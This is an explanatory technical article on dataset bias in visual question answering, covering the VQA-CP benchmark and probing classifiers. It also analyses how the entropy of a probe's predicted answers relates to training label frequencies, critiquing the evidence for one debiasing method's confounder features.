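# Testing Whether Bias Representations Encode a Dataset's Answer Distribution: What Probes and the Entropy of Predicted Answers Show

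## Background: dataset bias, answer distributions, probes and entropy

Dataset bias is a regularity in training data that lets a model predict the right answer without the reasoning the task's designers intended. A model that learns such a regularity can score well on test data from the same source and then fail on data from other sources. Some methods for correcting this first train a separate set of internal features, called a bias representation, to capture the bias so that the main model can discount it. One way to check what these features encode is to train a small classifier on them and look at its answers. Researchers have taken a classifier that keeps giving the same few answers as a sign that the features encode bias.

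### Answering questions about images

Visual question answering (VQA) is the task of answering a written question about an image. *VQA* (Agrawal, Lu and colleagues, 2015) proposed the open-ended version of the task and released a large dataset for it. Crowd workers wrote questions about photographs, and ten other workers answered each question in a word or a short phrase. A model's answer earns full marks if at least three of the ten workers gave it.

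People answered in their own words, but the models of the period chose from a fixed list of answers. Agrawal and colleagues kept the 1,000 most common answers, which cover 82.67% of the answers in their training and validation data, and trained a network to give each one a probability. The model outputs the answer with the highest probability. Later systems generate answers word by word, but Ma, Wang and colleagues (2023) noted in their survey, *Robust Visual Question Answering*, that research on bias had given this approach little attention. A fixed list makes bias easier to study because researchers can count how often each answer appears in the dataset and in a model's predictions.

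Researchers sort the questions into types by their opening words, such as "how many", "what color is the" and "what sport". *MUTANT* (2020), which presents a training method for VQA, reports 65 types. A type's answer distribution is the share of its questions that have each answer. *Greedy Gradient Ensemble for Robust Visual Question Answering* (Han, Wang and colleagues, 2021) writes it as p(a|t), the probability of answer a given question type t. The training set's answer distribution is also called the answer prior.

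A model can answer many questions about images correctly just by knowing which answers are common. *Making the V in VQA Matter* (Goyal, Khot and colleagues, 2016) reports that "tennis" is the correct answer to 41% of the questions that begin "What sport is" in the original VQA dataset, so a model could get these right by always replying "tennis" and ignoring the image. Familiarity with the dataset helps more than common sense on "what sport" questions. People who saw the question but not the image scored about 18%, while a model given only the question scored about 38%. Across the whole dataset, a baseline that always gives the most common training answer for the question type scored 37.54%, against 57.75% for the best model in the original VQA paper.

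The answer prior is only one kind of dataset bias. In *RUBi*, Cadene, Dancette and colleagues (2019) point out that when most bananas in the data are yellow, a model can link the words "what", "color" and "bananas" to "yellow" without checking the banana in the image. That shortcut is more specific than p(a|t) because it depends on a word that comes after the question type. Han and colleagues distinguish "distribution bias", the answer frequencies of a question type, from "shortcut bias", the links between particular questions and answers. Images can also supply shortcuts, as when a model reports the color of the most prominent object instead of the one in the question. A set of features could therefore encode a lot of dataset bias without encoding the answer distribution.

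### VQA-CP: a test set with different answers

When a dataset's creators split it at random, the training and test sets have nearly the same answer distribution, so the test does not penalize a model for relying on the prior. Agrawal, Batra and colleagues (2017) rearranged the VQA data in *Don't Just Assume; Look and Answer* to penalize this reliance. The resulting dataset, VQA-CP (for "changing priors"), has two versions, one for each edition of VQA.

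They first pooled the original training and validation questions, then grouped together all questions that share both a type and a correct answer. "What color is the dog?" with the answer "white" goes into the same group as "What color is the plate?" with the answer "white", but the same dog question with the answer "black" goes into a different group. A greedy procedure assigned each whole group to either the training set or the test set, picking training groups so that the words in the test questions and answers would also appear in training. It stopped adding to the test set at about a third of the data. In the second version, the training set has about 438,000 questions and the test set about 220,000, and the training questions contain 99% of the content words in the test questions.

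In the first version of VQA-CP, the most common answer to "what sport" questions is "tennis" in the training set and "skiing" in the test set. Both sets use the same kind of photographs, and the correct answer to a given question about a given photograph has not changed. Only the answer frequencies within each question type differ. A baseline that always gives the most common training answer for the question type drops from 35.13% on the original split to 8.39% on VQA-CP. In principle it should score zero, since no pairing of question type and answer appears in both sets. Agrawal and colleagues attribute the remaining score to disagreement among the people who supplied the answers.

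Because the most common training answers are wrong at test time in VQA-CP, a model can gain accuracy by avoiding them while still ignoring the image. Han and colleagues argue that this accounts for part of the improvement from some debiasing methods. A good score on VQA-CP shows that a model has stopped repeating the training prior, but it is weaker evidence that the model uses the image.

### Why debiasing methods build a model of the bias

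To discount bias, a training procedure needs an estimate of what the bias alone would predict. This usually comes from a second model, the bias model, which is trained to be as biased as possible. Examples that the bias model answers correctly then count for less in training and those it gets wrong count for more, so the main model learns mostly from examples where the bias fails. In the worked example in Cadene and colleagues, the loss (the error signal from which the main model learns) falls from 0.22 to 0.06 for a yellow banana and rises from 0.69 to 1.20 for a green one.

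The simplest bias model is a table of counts that gives p(a|t), the probability of each answer given the question type. Cho, Kim and colleagues (2022) argue in *Generative Bias for Robust Visual Question Answering* that such a table captures only part of the bias that a trained model picks up. They favor learning the bias instead of counting it, because the better the bias model learns the biases, the better the main model can avoid them.

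One common design is the question-only branch, a small network that receives the question but not the image. It is trained alongside the main model and removed afterwards. Another design uses low-capacity features. In *Debiasing Multimodal Models via Causal Information Minimization*, Patil, Maharana and Bansal (2023) compress a biased model's features into a few dimensions, expecting the simplest predictive patterns to survive, and treat the compressed features as the bias.

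A question-only branch cannot encode anything about the image because it never receives one. Low-capacity features come from a model that has processed both the image and the question, and compression isn't guaranteed to keep the bias and discard everything else. The features might contain some genuine visual information, or a shortcut other than the answer prior, so they need to be tested.

### Probes and classifier heads

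The standard tool for checking what a model's representations encode is a probe, a classifier trained on the model's frozen internal features to see what those features can predict. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, compared probes to thermometers, which take readings in many places without disturbing what they measure.

The procedure starts with a trained model whose weights the researcher no longer changes. The researcher runs a set of labeled examples through it and records the features h at the point of interest, say the layer that is supposed to hold the bias. Next comes a new classifier that sees only h and the labels. In the simplest case it is linear and has the form

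ŷ = softmax(Wh + b),

where W and b are the only numbers that training adjusts, and softmax turns the raw scores into probabilities that add up to one. Some researchers use a small neural network instead, which can pick up patterns that a linear probe would miss. Finally the researcher measures the probe's accuracy on examples that it did not train on. If accuracy is high, the label is decodable: a probe can recover it from the features. Whether the model itself makes any use of that information is a separate matter, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, points out that features can carry leftovers from earlier processing that no later step reads.

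In language research, a probe usually predicts some property that the model never had to predict. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, gives the example of a model trained to judge the sentiment of a text and a probe that predicts parts of speech from its features. For bias representations in VQA, the label is normally the answer itself, so the probe performs the original task using only the bias features. Belinkov also stresses that a probe's score depends on the choice of probe and probing data as well as on the model. The choice of data matters a good deal here because a probe that had learned only the answer prior would do tolerably well on an ordinary VQA test set and very badly on the VQA-CP test set, even with the same features. Scores also vary by chance between training runs, so *A Closer Look at How Fine-tuning Changes BERT* (2021), a study of a language model, reports the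 average and spread of five runs for each probe.

A classifier head is an output layer that can have the same formula as a probe, but it trains together with the features it reads. Training uses the head's errors to adjust those features, whereas a probe's errors change only the probe. Alain and Bengio explicitly block the probe's errors from reaching the features, which lets them take measurements even while the main model is still training. Good accuracy from a head shows that training succeeded in its aim of making the features predictive of the answer. A probe's accuracy is better evidence of what the features already encoded, because they were not adjusted to help the probe.

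### Entropy and KL divergence

Accuracy measures how often a probe is right. It does not describe the answers themselves, and for that researchers turn to entropy, a measure of how evenly a distribution spreads over its options. For a distribution p over answers a,

H(p) = −Σ p(a) log₂ p(a),

where the sum runs over all the answers and the result is in bits. Suppose there are only two answers, "yes" and "no". If each comes up half the time, the entropy is 1 bit, the most that two options allow. At 90% "yes" and 10% "no" it falls to about 0.47 bits, and if every answer is "yes" it is zero. With 1,000 possible answers the maximum is just under 10 bits.

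Entropy can describe a dataset as well as a model. Goyal and colleagues tried to weaken the answer prior in VQA by finding, for most questions, a second, similar image with a different correct answer. This raised the entropy of the answer distributions, averaged over question types, by 56%. Measuring entropy within each type matters because pooling the types can hide bias. In the original data, the answer to questions that begin "Is there a clock" is "yes" 98% of the time, and the answer to those that begin "Is the man standing" is "no" 69% of the time. A mix of the two can contain nearly equal numbers of "yes" and "no" answers, and so have an entropy near 1 bit, even though the opening words still predict most of the answers.

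The same entropy formula applies to a probe's predicted answers. Researchers can compute it from the top answers alone, from averaged probabilities, or separately for each question, and these methods measure different things.

Entropy also does not depend on which answers are common. A probe that predicts "tennis" 90% of the time and "skiing" 10% has the same entropy as one with the proportions reversed. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, D(p‖q) = Σ p(a) log₂ [p(a)/q(a)], compares two distributions answer by answer. It is zero when p and q are equal and grows as they become more different. For the two sports probes, it is about 2.5 bits.

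If a bias representation encodes the training set's answer distribution, its features for "what sport" questions carry the training set's lean toward "tennis", and likewise for other question types. Low entropy in the answers that a probe predicts from the representation is not enough to show this, because a probe learns from labels as well as features. If the features contain no information, the probe can do no better than predict the most common answer in its training labels. In VQA that answer is "yes", so the probe would answer "yes" to every question and the entropy of its answers would be zero.

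## A case study: probing the confounder features of a visual question answering model

The compressed bias features that Patil and colleagues built in 2023 make a useful case study because the evidence about them includes a probe, the entropy of the probe's answers and a classifier head. The features came from LXMERT, a 2019 vision-language model with about 200 million parameters, and the main test was the second version of VQA-CP. LXMERT's usual pretraining data include the VQA questions that VQA-CP reshuffles, so Patil and colleagues trained the model from scratch to avoid training it on test questions. This model scored 41.2% on the VQA-CP test set, and their two debiasing methods, ATE-D and TE-D, raised the score to 42.2% and 43.4%, respectively.

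These gains were modest even in 2023. In the same comparison, the method of Cho and colleagues reached 52.8% with LXMERT as its base model. *Integrating Object Interaction Self-Attention and GAN-Based Debiasing for Visual Question Answering* (2025) reported 60.23% with a base model older than LXMERT.

### Two ways to build the confounder features

Patil and colleagues treat dataset bias as a confounder, which in causal inference means a variable that influences both a supposed cause and its effect. The supposed cause is M, the model's combined features for the image and the question, and the effect is the answer A. The confounder C stands for anything in the dataset that makes certain features and answers occur together when the features are not a good reason for the answer. For example, if most training questions about an object's color show the object in the center of the picture, a model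 may learn to report the color of whatever is in the center.

Nobody can observe C directly, so both methods compute a substitute from LXMERT's features. Both assume that limited capacity will isolate the bias, because shortcuts are the simplest patterns that predict the answers. Patil and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which networks with limited capacity preferentially encoded shortcuts.

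ATE-D takes its name from the average treatment effect. To estimate how M affects A without the confounder's influence, one averages over the confounder's possible values:

P(A | do(M)) = E_c[P(A | M, c)],

where do(M) means setting M by intervention instead of just observing it. To get values for c, Patil and colleagues collect the biased model's features for all the training examples and train a small autoencoder on them. An autoencoder is a network that squeezes its input into a short code and then tries to rebuild the input from that code. Its training minimizes the distance between the original features and the rebuilt ones. Patil and colleagues then cluster the codes and keep 10 representatives as a "dictionary" D of confounders.

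The features for one example are a sequence of vectors r₁, …, r_k. ATE-D multiplies each vector by a weight:

w_i = 1 − (1/|D|) Σ_j s(F_enc(r_i), g_j),

where F_enc is the autoencoder's encoder, the g_j are the dictionary entries, and s is cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors pointing the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. A vector whose average similarity to the 10 entries is 0.8 shrinks to a fifth of its size, while one with an average of 0.1 keeps nine tenths. The average over confounders thus takes place inside the weight, and the model makes only one prediction per question.

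The autoencoder is trained without answers, so it learns whatever helps to rebuild the features. That could be the shortcuts, but it could equally be common visual content, such as whether a scene is indoors. The reweighting also cannot shrink a shortcut without shrinking any real visual evidence that the same vector carries.

TE-D, whose name comes from the total effect, does use the answers. It compresses the biased feature z_θ into a low-dimensional confounder feature z_c, and a classifier head learns to predict the answer from z_c. Training minimizes the head's cross-entropy, the standard penalty for giving a correct answer low probability. At the same time it minimizes the rate-distortion function,

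R(Z, ε) = ½ log₂ det(I + (d / nε²) ZZᵀ),

which estimates how many bits per vector it would take to store the n vectors in Z, each with d dimensions, at a precision set by ε. The determinant is a product with one factor for each independent direction in which the features vary, so its logarithm is a sum of separate costs. A direction with a factor of 16 costs 2 bits. A direction with no variation has a factor of 1 and costs nothing. Training therefore tends to flatten any direction that does too little for the head's predictions to justify its cost.

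The debiased feature is the difference between the other two:

z_te = z_θ − z_c.

Patil and colleagues train the whole system on the sum L_con + L_ce + L_ce^conf + αR(Z_c, ε). L_con is a contrastive loss meant to push the debiased feature away from the confounder feature, L_ce is the loss for the main answer, L_ce^conf is the loss for the confounder head, and α sets the strength of the compression term R(Z_c, ε). They block the confounder head's errors from reaching LXMERT, so learning z_c does not itself make the underlying model more biased.

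TE-D's compression favors features that take little capacity to store and predict answers well, and some of those are legitimate. For example, whether a picture shows a tennis court is a simple fact that often helps answer a "what sport" question correctly. Some biases may also compress poorly. *Compressing And Debiasing Vision-Language Pre-Trained Models for Visual Question Answering* (2022) reports experiments that removed different shares of the weights of a biased LXMERT. On VQA-CP, accuracy on number questions varied with the share removed, while accuracy on yes/no questions stayed fairly stable until 90% of the weights were gone. The paper's explanation is that language bias for number questions occupies a large proportion of the weights. The number of weights in a model is not the same as the width of a feature vector, so this doesn't refute the capacity assumption, but a narrow representation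 may well capture some biases better than others.

### The evidence from the probe and the classifier head

For ATE-D, Patil and colleagues first reversed the weighting, so that features similar to the confounders counted for more instead of less. They report that this significantly lowered accuracy on test data with a different answer distribution, but don't say by how much. The result fits the idea that the confounder features carry shortcuts. The evidence would be more convincing alongside the same test on ordinary data, where relying more on a shortcut should do little harm. If accuracy fell there too, the more likely explanation would be that the reversed weights disrupt the model.

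They then trained a non-linear probe to answer the VQA questions from the confounder features. It reached 25% accuracy, and its predicted answers had lower entropy than those predicted from "unbiased features". They write that "lower entropy suggests higher bias in the semantic concepts encoded in the confounders."

Neither the paper nor Patil and colleagues' conference poster gives the two entropy values, so the size of the difference is unknown. It is also unclear whether they computed entropy from the probe's top answers or from its probabilities, and whether they did so over all the questions together or separately for each question type. They do not specify which features they call unbiased or how accurate the probe was on them. That accuracy matters because a probe trained on features with little information also gives low-entropy answers.

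Patil and colleagues also do not report the probe's size, training data or training time. They report no control, such as the same probe on random features, to show how much of the result comes from the probe itself. They ran all their experiments with a single random seed, so we cannot tell how much the probe's accuracy or entropy would vary between training runs. They use resampling to test the significance of some of the accuracy gains, but this cannot replace a second training run.

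For TE-D, the evidence comes from the classifier head trained together with z_c. The head scored 28% on the VQA-CP test set, while the full model scored 44% according to the text and 43.4% according to the results table. Because training shaped z_c to make this head accurate, the head's score is weaker evidence of what LXMERT's own features contained before this training than a probe's score would be.

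Patil and colleagues also compared the head's most frequent answer for each question type with the most frequent answers in the training and test sets. The head's answers matched the training set's, even though it was answering test questions. This is more informative than low entropy because it shows which answers the head favors. But the head learned from training labels, so it would lean toward the common training answers even if z_c contained only the question type. A biased LXMERT might show the same match, and the comparison does not include LXMERT's answers.

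### What a stored answer prior would score

Simple baselines on the VQA-CP test set show how 25% and 28% compare with what the training set's answer prior alone would score.

Agrawal and colleagues, who introduced VQA-CP, report scores for always giving the most common training answer to a question type and for a trained model that sees only the question. They also test Stacked Attention Networks, an early model that uses the image. *On the Value of Out-of-Distribution Testing* (Teney, Kafle and colleagues, 2020) draws answers at random from each question type's training distribution, then tries an inverted version that favors answers that were rare in training. *An Empirical Study on the Language Modal in Visual Question Answering* (Peng, Wei and colleagues, 2023) trains a newer question-only model on normal questions and on reordered ones such as "the flower what color is?"

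| Accuracy on the VQA-CP v2 test set (%) | Overall | Yes/no | Number | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most common training answer for the question type | 8.76 | 19.36 | 11.70 | 2.39 |
| Random draw from the training distribution | 10.44 | 25.87 | 9.27 | 2.57 |
| Older question-only model | 15.95 | 35.09 | 11.63 | 7.11 |
| Newer question-only model | 21.37 | 41.01 | 12.14 | 13.61 |
| Newer question-only model, reordered training questions | 27.80 | 53.64 | 39.32 | 11.09 |
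| Random draw from the inverted training distribution | 31.81 | 83.25 | 49.30 | 0.02 |
| Stacked Attention Networks (question and image) | 24.96 | 38.35 | 11.14 | 21.74 |
| LXMERT, trained from scratch | 41.2 | 44.1 | 13.9 | 47.2 |
| TE-D classifier head | 28 | not reported | not reported | not reported |

The TE-D head scores about three times as high as a stored prior would. It must therefore give an answer other than the most common training answer on many questions, even though it still predicts that answer most often within each question type. If it gave the most common training answer to half the test questions and got 9% of those right, it would need to get about 47% of the other half right to reach 28% overall.

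The ATE-D probe's 25% is harder to interpret because Patil and colleagues do not name the data they measured it on. If they used the VQA-CP test set, this probe also did far better than a stored prior. If they used questions with the same answer distribution as the training set, it did worse than the prior alone, since random draws from the prior scored 37.62% on 8,000 questions that Teney and colleagues held out from the VQA-CP training set.

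If both figures come from the VQA-CP test set, the features encode more than the answer distribution of each question type. Some of the extra information could be finer language patterns, like the link between "bananas" and "yellow". The newer question-only model, which can use such patterns, gets 21.37%. The rest might come from the image. That would fit the aim of Patil and colleagues, who wanted their confounders to include biases that involve the image and question together.

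But a model can score 25% or 28% without an image. Peng and colleagues' question-only model scored 24.87% when they removed the question type from its training questions, and 27.80% when they moved the question type to the end. They attribute the improvement from reordering to weaker learning of the priors tied to question types. So a model can score higher on this test set because it has learned less of the answer prior. A score of 28% might come from a feature that captured the prior only loosely, which is nearly the opposite of what Patil and colleagues take it to show.

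The inverted draw in the table reaches 31.81% using only the question type, but it is a less plausible explanation. It works because answers that are common in training are rare in the VQA-CP test set, and a probe or head trained only on training labels has no direct way to learn this. The probe or head could still benefit by accident if someone chose its settings or stopping point based on test scores. VQA-CP has no official validation set, and Teney and colleagues found that for most VQA-CP methods, researchers selected models on the test set.

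Patil and colleagues report only the TE-D head's overall score, but a breakdown by answer type would help to separate these explanations. The scores in the table imply that about 29% of the test questions are yes/no questions, 15% ask for a number and 56% are of other kinds. If the head matched the newer question-only model on number and other questions, it would need about 64% on yes/no questions to reach 28% overall. That is possible without an image, since another of Peng and colleagues' question-only models, trained on questions with the words in reverse order, got 66.02% on them. If the head instead matched the newer question-only model on yes/no and number questions, it would need about 25% on the others. That is nearly double the question-only score and would be good evidence of information from the image.

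Patil and colleagues do break down the full debiased models' accuracy by question type, which gives some indirect evidence. TE-D improved LXMERT's accuracy most on yes/no questions, by 4.2 points, as one would expect if z_c held a strong yes/no prior. ATE-D's gain came mainly from "other" questions, where accuracy rose by 1.8 points, while accuracy on yes/no questions fell by 0.5. With one seed, half a point could be noise. Still, the result gives no sign that ATE-D's dictionary captured the yes/no prior, even though Patil and colleagues say the bias is stronger in yes/no questions.

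Their results on GQA-OOD, which separates test questions with common answers from those with rare answers, suggest the same conclusion. Discounting an answer prior ought to help most with rare answers, but ATE-D improved accuracy by 1.0 point on rare answers and 2.2 points on common ones, and TE-D by 1.6 and 2.4 points. The methods may be removing some other bias, or just improving the features in general.

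### How much of the training set a few answers cover

The remaining evidence for TE-D is that its bias features account for just 0.34% of the answer vocabulary but cover about 67% of the training questions. This concentration looks less extreme when the 0.34% is expressed as a number of answers.

Patil and colleagues do not give the size of their answer vocabulary. *Adaptive Transformers for Learning Multimodal Representations* (2020) used LXMERT with 3,129 possible answers on VQA v2, and 0.34% of that is between 10 and 11 answers. *LPF* (2021), a debiasing method tested on VQA-CP, has 3,000 outputs, so 0.34% is about 10. The size depends on how often an answer must appear in the training data to be included. *Tips and Tricks for Visual Question Answering* (2017) used a range of cut-offs that produced vocabularies of 1,961 to 3,793 answers, and 0.34% of those is about 7 to 13 answers.

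A few answers cover much of any VQA dataset. In the original VQA paper, Agrawal and colleagues list the most common ones. "Yes" makes up 22.82% of all the answers that workers gave, and "no" makes up 15.35%. The next most common are "2", "1", "white", "3", "red", "blue", "4", "green" and "black". Together these 11 answers account for 52%. The top 7 account for 48% and the top 13 for 53%, so the uncertainty about the vocabulary makes little difference.

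These frequencies come from the first edition of VQA and count each worker's answer separately, so they are only a rough guide to the VQA-CP training set, where the true share is probably higher. *Visual Question Answering with Prior Class Semantics* (2020) reports that over 37% of the questions in VQA v2 are answered "yes" or "no". Such questions make up only about 29% of the VQA-CP test set, so they must make up about 41% of its training set. If the next nine answers cover another 14%, as in the first edition, the total is 55%. Counting one agreed answer per question, instead of ten individual answers, would probably raise the total further by removing stray responses.

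So a list of the most common answers, compiled without any model, would cover well over half of the training questions. Patil and colleagues do not report the answer counts needed to tell whether it would reach 67%. At least most of the 67%, though, comes from the dataset and would appear regardless of what z_c contained.

The wording leaves some doubt about what they counted. In the paper, the answers are "covering" the training questions, and on the poster and in the Patil and colleagues slides, they "address" them. The most natural reading is that one of these answers is correct for 67% of the training questions. The wording could also mean that the head gives one of these answers to 67% of the questions. In that case the figure describes the head, but it is hard to interpret without the same count for LXMERT. An accurate model would also give these answers to more than half of the training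 questions, because they are correct that often.

### The sufficiency score

Patil and colleagues also proposed a measure of how far a model relies on a spurious part of its input, such as the opening words of a question. They call it the sufficiency score, λ. It starts from the certainty of a prediction, which they define as the KL divergence between the predicted answer distribution and the uniform distribution U, in which every answer is equally likely. For K possible answers,

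KL(p‖U) = log₂ K − H(p),

so certainty is high when the entropy of the prediction is low. The sufficiency score compares the certainty that remains when the model receives only the spurious part x^s with its certainty on the full input x, summed over a group of questions:

λ = Σ KL(f(y | x^s) ‖ U) / Σ KL(f(y | x) ‖ U).

They computed λ for questions beginning "Are these" and "Is this person", two types with a strong bias in the VQA-CP training set. They masked the rest of each question and kept the image. λ is high when a model becomes certain of its answer from only the opening words and the image, so good debiasing should lower it. Both methods scored lower than LXMERT on both question types, and TE-D scored lower than ATE-D.

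The appendix to the same paper instead defines λ as the share of certainty that comes from the *non-spurious* part of the input, computed by masking the opening words and keeping the rest. Good debiasing should raise this score. But the appendix's formula has the spurious part in the numerator, as in the main text. The poster, the slides and the caption of the results chart also follow the main text, so Patil and colleagues probably used that version. Under the appendix's definition, the same drop in λ would mean that debiasing had failed. Subtracting one version from 100% doesn't give the other, because the certainties from the two parts of a question need not add up to the certainty from the whole.

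Even in the main text's version, λ can be high for a model that has no preference between "yes" and "no". Suppose a model has 1,024 possible answers, so its maximum certainty is 10 bits. Given only "Are these" and an image, it assigns "yes" and "no" a probability of one half each. The entropy is 1 bit, so the certainty is 9 bits. Given the full question, it assigns 90% to "yes" and 10% to "no", which raises the certainty to about 9.5 bits and makes λ about 94%. A model that assigned 90% to "yes" and 10% to "no" both before and after seeing the rest of the question would score 100%. Most of the score therefore reflects narrowing the answer to the right type, which is a legitimate use of the opening words.

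The score also applies to the finished model's predictions, so a lower λ for TE-D is evidence that the debiased model relies less on the opening words. This score does not test whether the information about those words moved into z_c.

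## What the entropy of predicted answers measures

A probe gives a separate list of probabilities for each question, so researchers have to combine thousands of these lists to report a single entropy. The three common ways to do this can give very different results. When the features contain no information, one method can give zero bits while the other two give nearly two. Saying that some features have "lower entropy" therefore means little unless we know which method produced the figure.

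### Three entropies for one probe

Suppose a probe answers N questions by choosing among K possible answers, and p_i(a) is the probability it gives to answer a on question i.

Top-answer entropy uses only the most probable answer to each question. The researcher counts how often each answer ranks first and computes the entropy of those shares. A top answer of "white" counts the same whether its probability is 41% or 99%.

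Average-probability entropy takes the runners-up into account. The researcher averages the probabilities over all the questions,

p̄(a) = (1/N) Σ_i p_i(a),

and then computes H(p̄).

Per-question entropy is the average of H(p_i) over all questions. It measures how unsure the probe is about individual questions, but not how much its answers vary from question to question. A probe that is always certain of "yes" has a per-question entropy of zero, and so does a probe that is always certain of the correct answer.

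Statisticians face a similar choice when they estimate how common each class is in unlabeled data. *A Semiparametric Efficient Approach To Label Shift Estimation and Quantification* (2022) describes one method that counts a classifier's top answers and another that averages its probabilities. The two can give very different results. *Addressing Discretization-Induced Bias in Demographic Prediction* (Dong, Schein and colleagues, 2024) studied a commercial file of US voters in which the vendor records the race or ethnicity that a model rates most likely for each person. In North Carolina, the file showed 28.2% fewer African-American voters than self-reports did. Errors in the model's probabilities accounted for 16.3 points of the shortfall, and keeping only the top category accounted for the other 11.9.

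### How the entropies are related

Average-probability entropy is the sum of two parts:

H(p̄) = (1/N) Σ_i H(p_i) + (1/N) Σ_i D(p_i‖p̄).

The first part is the mean per-question entropy, and the second is the mean KL divergence of each prediction from the average prediction. To prove this, write out the second part:

(1/N) Σ_i D(p_i‖p̄) = (1/N) Σ_i Σ_a p_i(a) log₂ p_i(a) − (1/N) Σ_i Σ_a p_i(a) log₂ p̄(a).

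The first term on the right is minus the mean per-question entropy. In the second term, log₂ p̄(a) is the same for every question, so averaging over questions replaces p_i(a) with p̄(a) and leaves −Σ_a p̄(a) log₂ p̄(a), which is H(p̄). Moving the mean per-question entropy to the other side gives the result.

A probe can therefore have high average-probability entropy because its predictions are uncertain for every question, or because it makes confident predictions that differ from one question to the next. The KL term separates these cases because it is zero when the probe makes the same prediction for every question and grows as the predictions differ more. *CAMA* (Kang and Guo, 2026) uses the same identity to adapt image classifiers to new data. It rewards a high KL term, which favors predictions that are confident for each image but varied across a batch.

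Top-answer entropy does not appear in the identity. It equals average-probability entropy when the probe is certain of every answer, but otherwise the two can differ greatly.

### What training fixes in advance

A softmax probe computes its probabilities from Wh_i + b, where h_i is the vector of features for question i. The vector b is the intercept, which has one number for each answer and is the same for every question. Training minimizes the cross-entropy loss,

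L = −(1/N) Σ_i ln p_i(y_i),

where y_i is the correct answer. The derivative of this loss with respect to the intercept for answer a is

∂L/∂b_a = (1/N) Σ_i [p_i(a) − 1(y_i = a)] = p̄(a) − f(a),

where 1(y_i = a) is 1 if a is the correct answer and 0 otherwise, and f(a) is the share of training questions with answer a. At the minimum the derivative is zero, so p̄(a) = f(a). On average, the probe reproduces the answer frequencies of its training data.

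This equation doesn't contain the features, so it holds whether they are excellent or random noise. The average-probability entropy on the training data therefore always equals the entropy of the training answers, and it can't be used to distinguish a biased representation from an unbiased one.

In *On the Learning Property of Logistic and Softmax Losses*, Li, Li and colleagues (2020) derived this condition for image classifiers and checked it in simulations. When one of two classes is ten times as common as the other, the condition implies that the average probability given to the wrong class is ten times as high for rare examples as for common ones. Over 100 runs, the average ratio was 10.05 for logistic regression and 10.12 for a small neural network. *Flat Loss, Evolving Features* (2026), a theoretical study of networks that learn modular addition, proves a version for any table of raw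 scores on a training set in which every class occurs. Exactly one set of intercepts minimizes the loss, up to a constant added to all of them, and it makes each class's summed probabilities equal its count.

Insurers call a similar result the balance property. They value it because the prices a model sets should add up to the claims it was fitted to. In *The Balance Property*, Wüthrich (2026) traces the result for generalized linear models, which include logistic regression, to the statisticians Nelder and Wedderburn. He points out that it follows from the fitting procedure alone, so it holds however the data arose.

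The result does have conditions:

- **The intercept must be free.** Many researchers add a penalty on large weights to the loss. If the penalty includes (μ/2) Σ_a b_a², training settles where f(a) − p̄(a) = μb_a, and answers with large positive intercepts get too little probability. Weighting some answers more heavily in the loss also changes the frequencies that the probe reproduces.
- **Training must converge.** *One-Shot Individual Claims Reserving* (2026) notes that networks trained by stochastic gradient descent, the usual method, fail to satisfy the balance property. *From Chain-Ladder to Individual Claims Reserving* (2026) links the problem to stopping training early and corrects it by rescaling the predictions.
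- **The data must be the training data.** In an insurance example in *Model Comparison and Calibration Assessment* (2022), a model with the balance property had an average error of exactly zero on its training data and 125 on new data, where the average claim was about 13,000. The match is therefore close on new data from the same source, but it can fail badly on a test set with different answer frequencies, such as VQA-CP.

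Some VQA models replace the softmax with a separate sigmoid for each answer, which turns each raw score into a number between 0 and 1 independently of the others. The derivative has the same form as with the softmax, so each answer's average output equals its average target score in the training data. But the outputs for one question may not add up to 1, so computing an entropy requires rescaling them first. Dividing the averages by their total preserves the training proportions, but rescaling each question's outputs before averaging generally does not.

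For a linear probe, a similar equation holds for every feature:

Σ_i h_ij [p_i(a) − 1(y_i = a)] = 0,

where h_ij is the value of feature j on question i. If one feature is 1 for "what color" questions and 0 for all others, the average prediction for those questions must match their own answer distribution, p(a|t). *Model Comparison and Calibration Assessment* makes the same point about categories such as gender. Features that clearly mark the question type will thus reproduce the training prior of every type on the training data, even if they also contain everything needed to answer correctly.

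If the loss includes no penalty, the equations for W and b together also make the mean per-question entropy equal to the training loss, measured in the same units. This follows from multiplying each equation by its weight or intercept and adding the results. On training data, then, neither the average-probability entropy nor the mean per-question entropy adds information beyond the label frequencies and the loss.

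The entropy of top answers can still differ between representations on the training data. If Patil and colleagues' probe converged under these conditions, they must have computed the lower entropy they report for their confounder features from top answers, from per-question entropies, or on data other than the training set.

### An example with four colors

Suppose that 40% of the answers to a set of color questions are "white", 30% are "blue", 20% are "red" and 10% are "green". The entropy of this distribution is 1.846 bits. Suppose also that we train the same probe on four representations that contain different amounts of information about the object's color, and that the probe makes the best possible use of each.

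If the features contain no information about the answer, the probe predicts the training frequencies for every question. Its top answer is always "white", so the top-answer entropy is zero. If the features only separate white and blue objects from red and green ones, the probe gives "white" a probability of 4/7 in the first group and "red" a probability of 2/3 in the second. Its top answer is then "white" for 70% of the questions and "red" for 30%, so the entropy is 0.881 bits.

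| What the features reveal | Accuracy | Top-answer entropy | Average-probability entropy | Per-question entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 40% | 0 | 1.846 | 1.846 |
| Whether the object is red | 60% | 0.722 | 1.846 | 1.125 |
| White or blue versus red or green | 60% | 0.881 | 1.846 | 0.965 |
| The exact color | 100% | 1.846 | 1.846 | 0 |

Top-answer entropy rises here as the features reveal more, so a low value can simply mean that the features are weak.

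Dong and colleagues prove a general version of this for calibrated classifiers, whose predicted probabilities match how often they are right. The top answer is always the most common class if the features are uninformative, and the top answers have the correct frequencies if the features are perfect. Between these extremes, the average error of the predicted probabilities limits how far any class can be overrepresented among the top answers.

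This can happen even when the features carry information about the class. In *Feature-Wise Bias Amplification*, Leino, Black and colleagues (2018) analyze two classes whose features follow overlapping bell curves. If 75% of the examples belong to one class and the curves' centers are half a standard deviation apart, their formula implies that the best possible classifier picks the common class 98.8% of the time. The entropy of its top answers is about 0.09 bits, compared with 0.81 for the true classes. Leino and colleagues show that any attempt to remove this skew would make the classifier less accurate.

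More information doesn't always raise top-answer entropy, however. Suppose 60% of answers are "yes", and a feature splits the questions into two halves, one with 80% "yes" answers and the other with 40%. The probe predicts "yes" for the first half and "no" for the second, so its top-answer entropy is 1 bit. A perfect probe would have a lower entropy, 0.971 bits.

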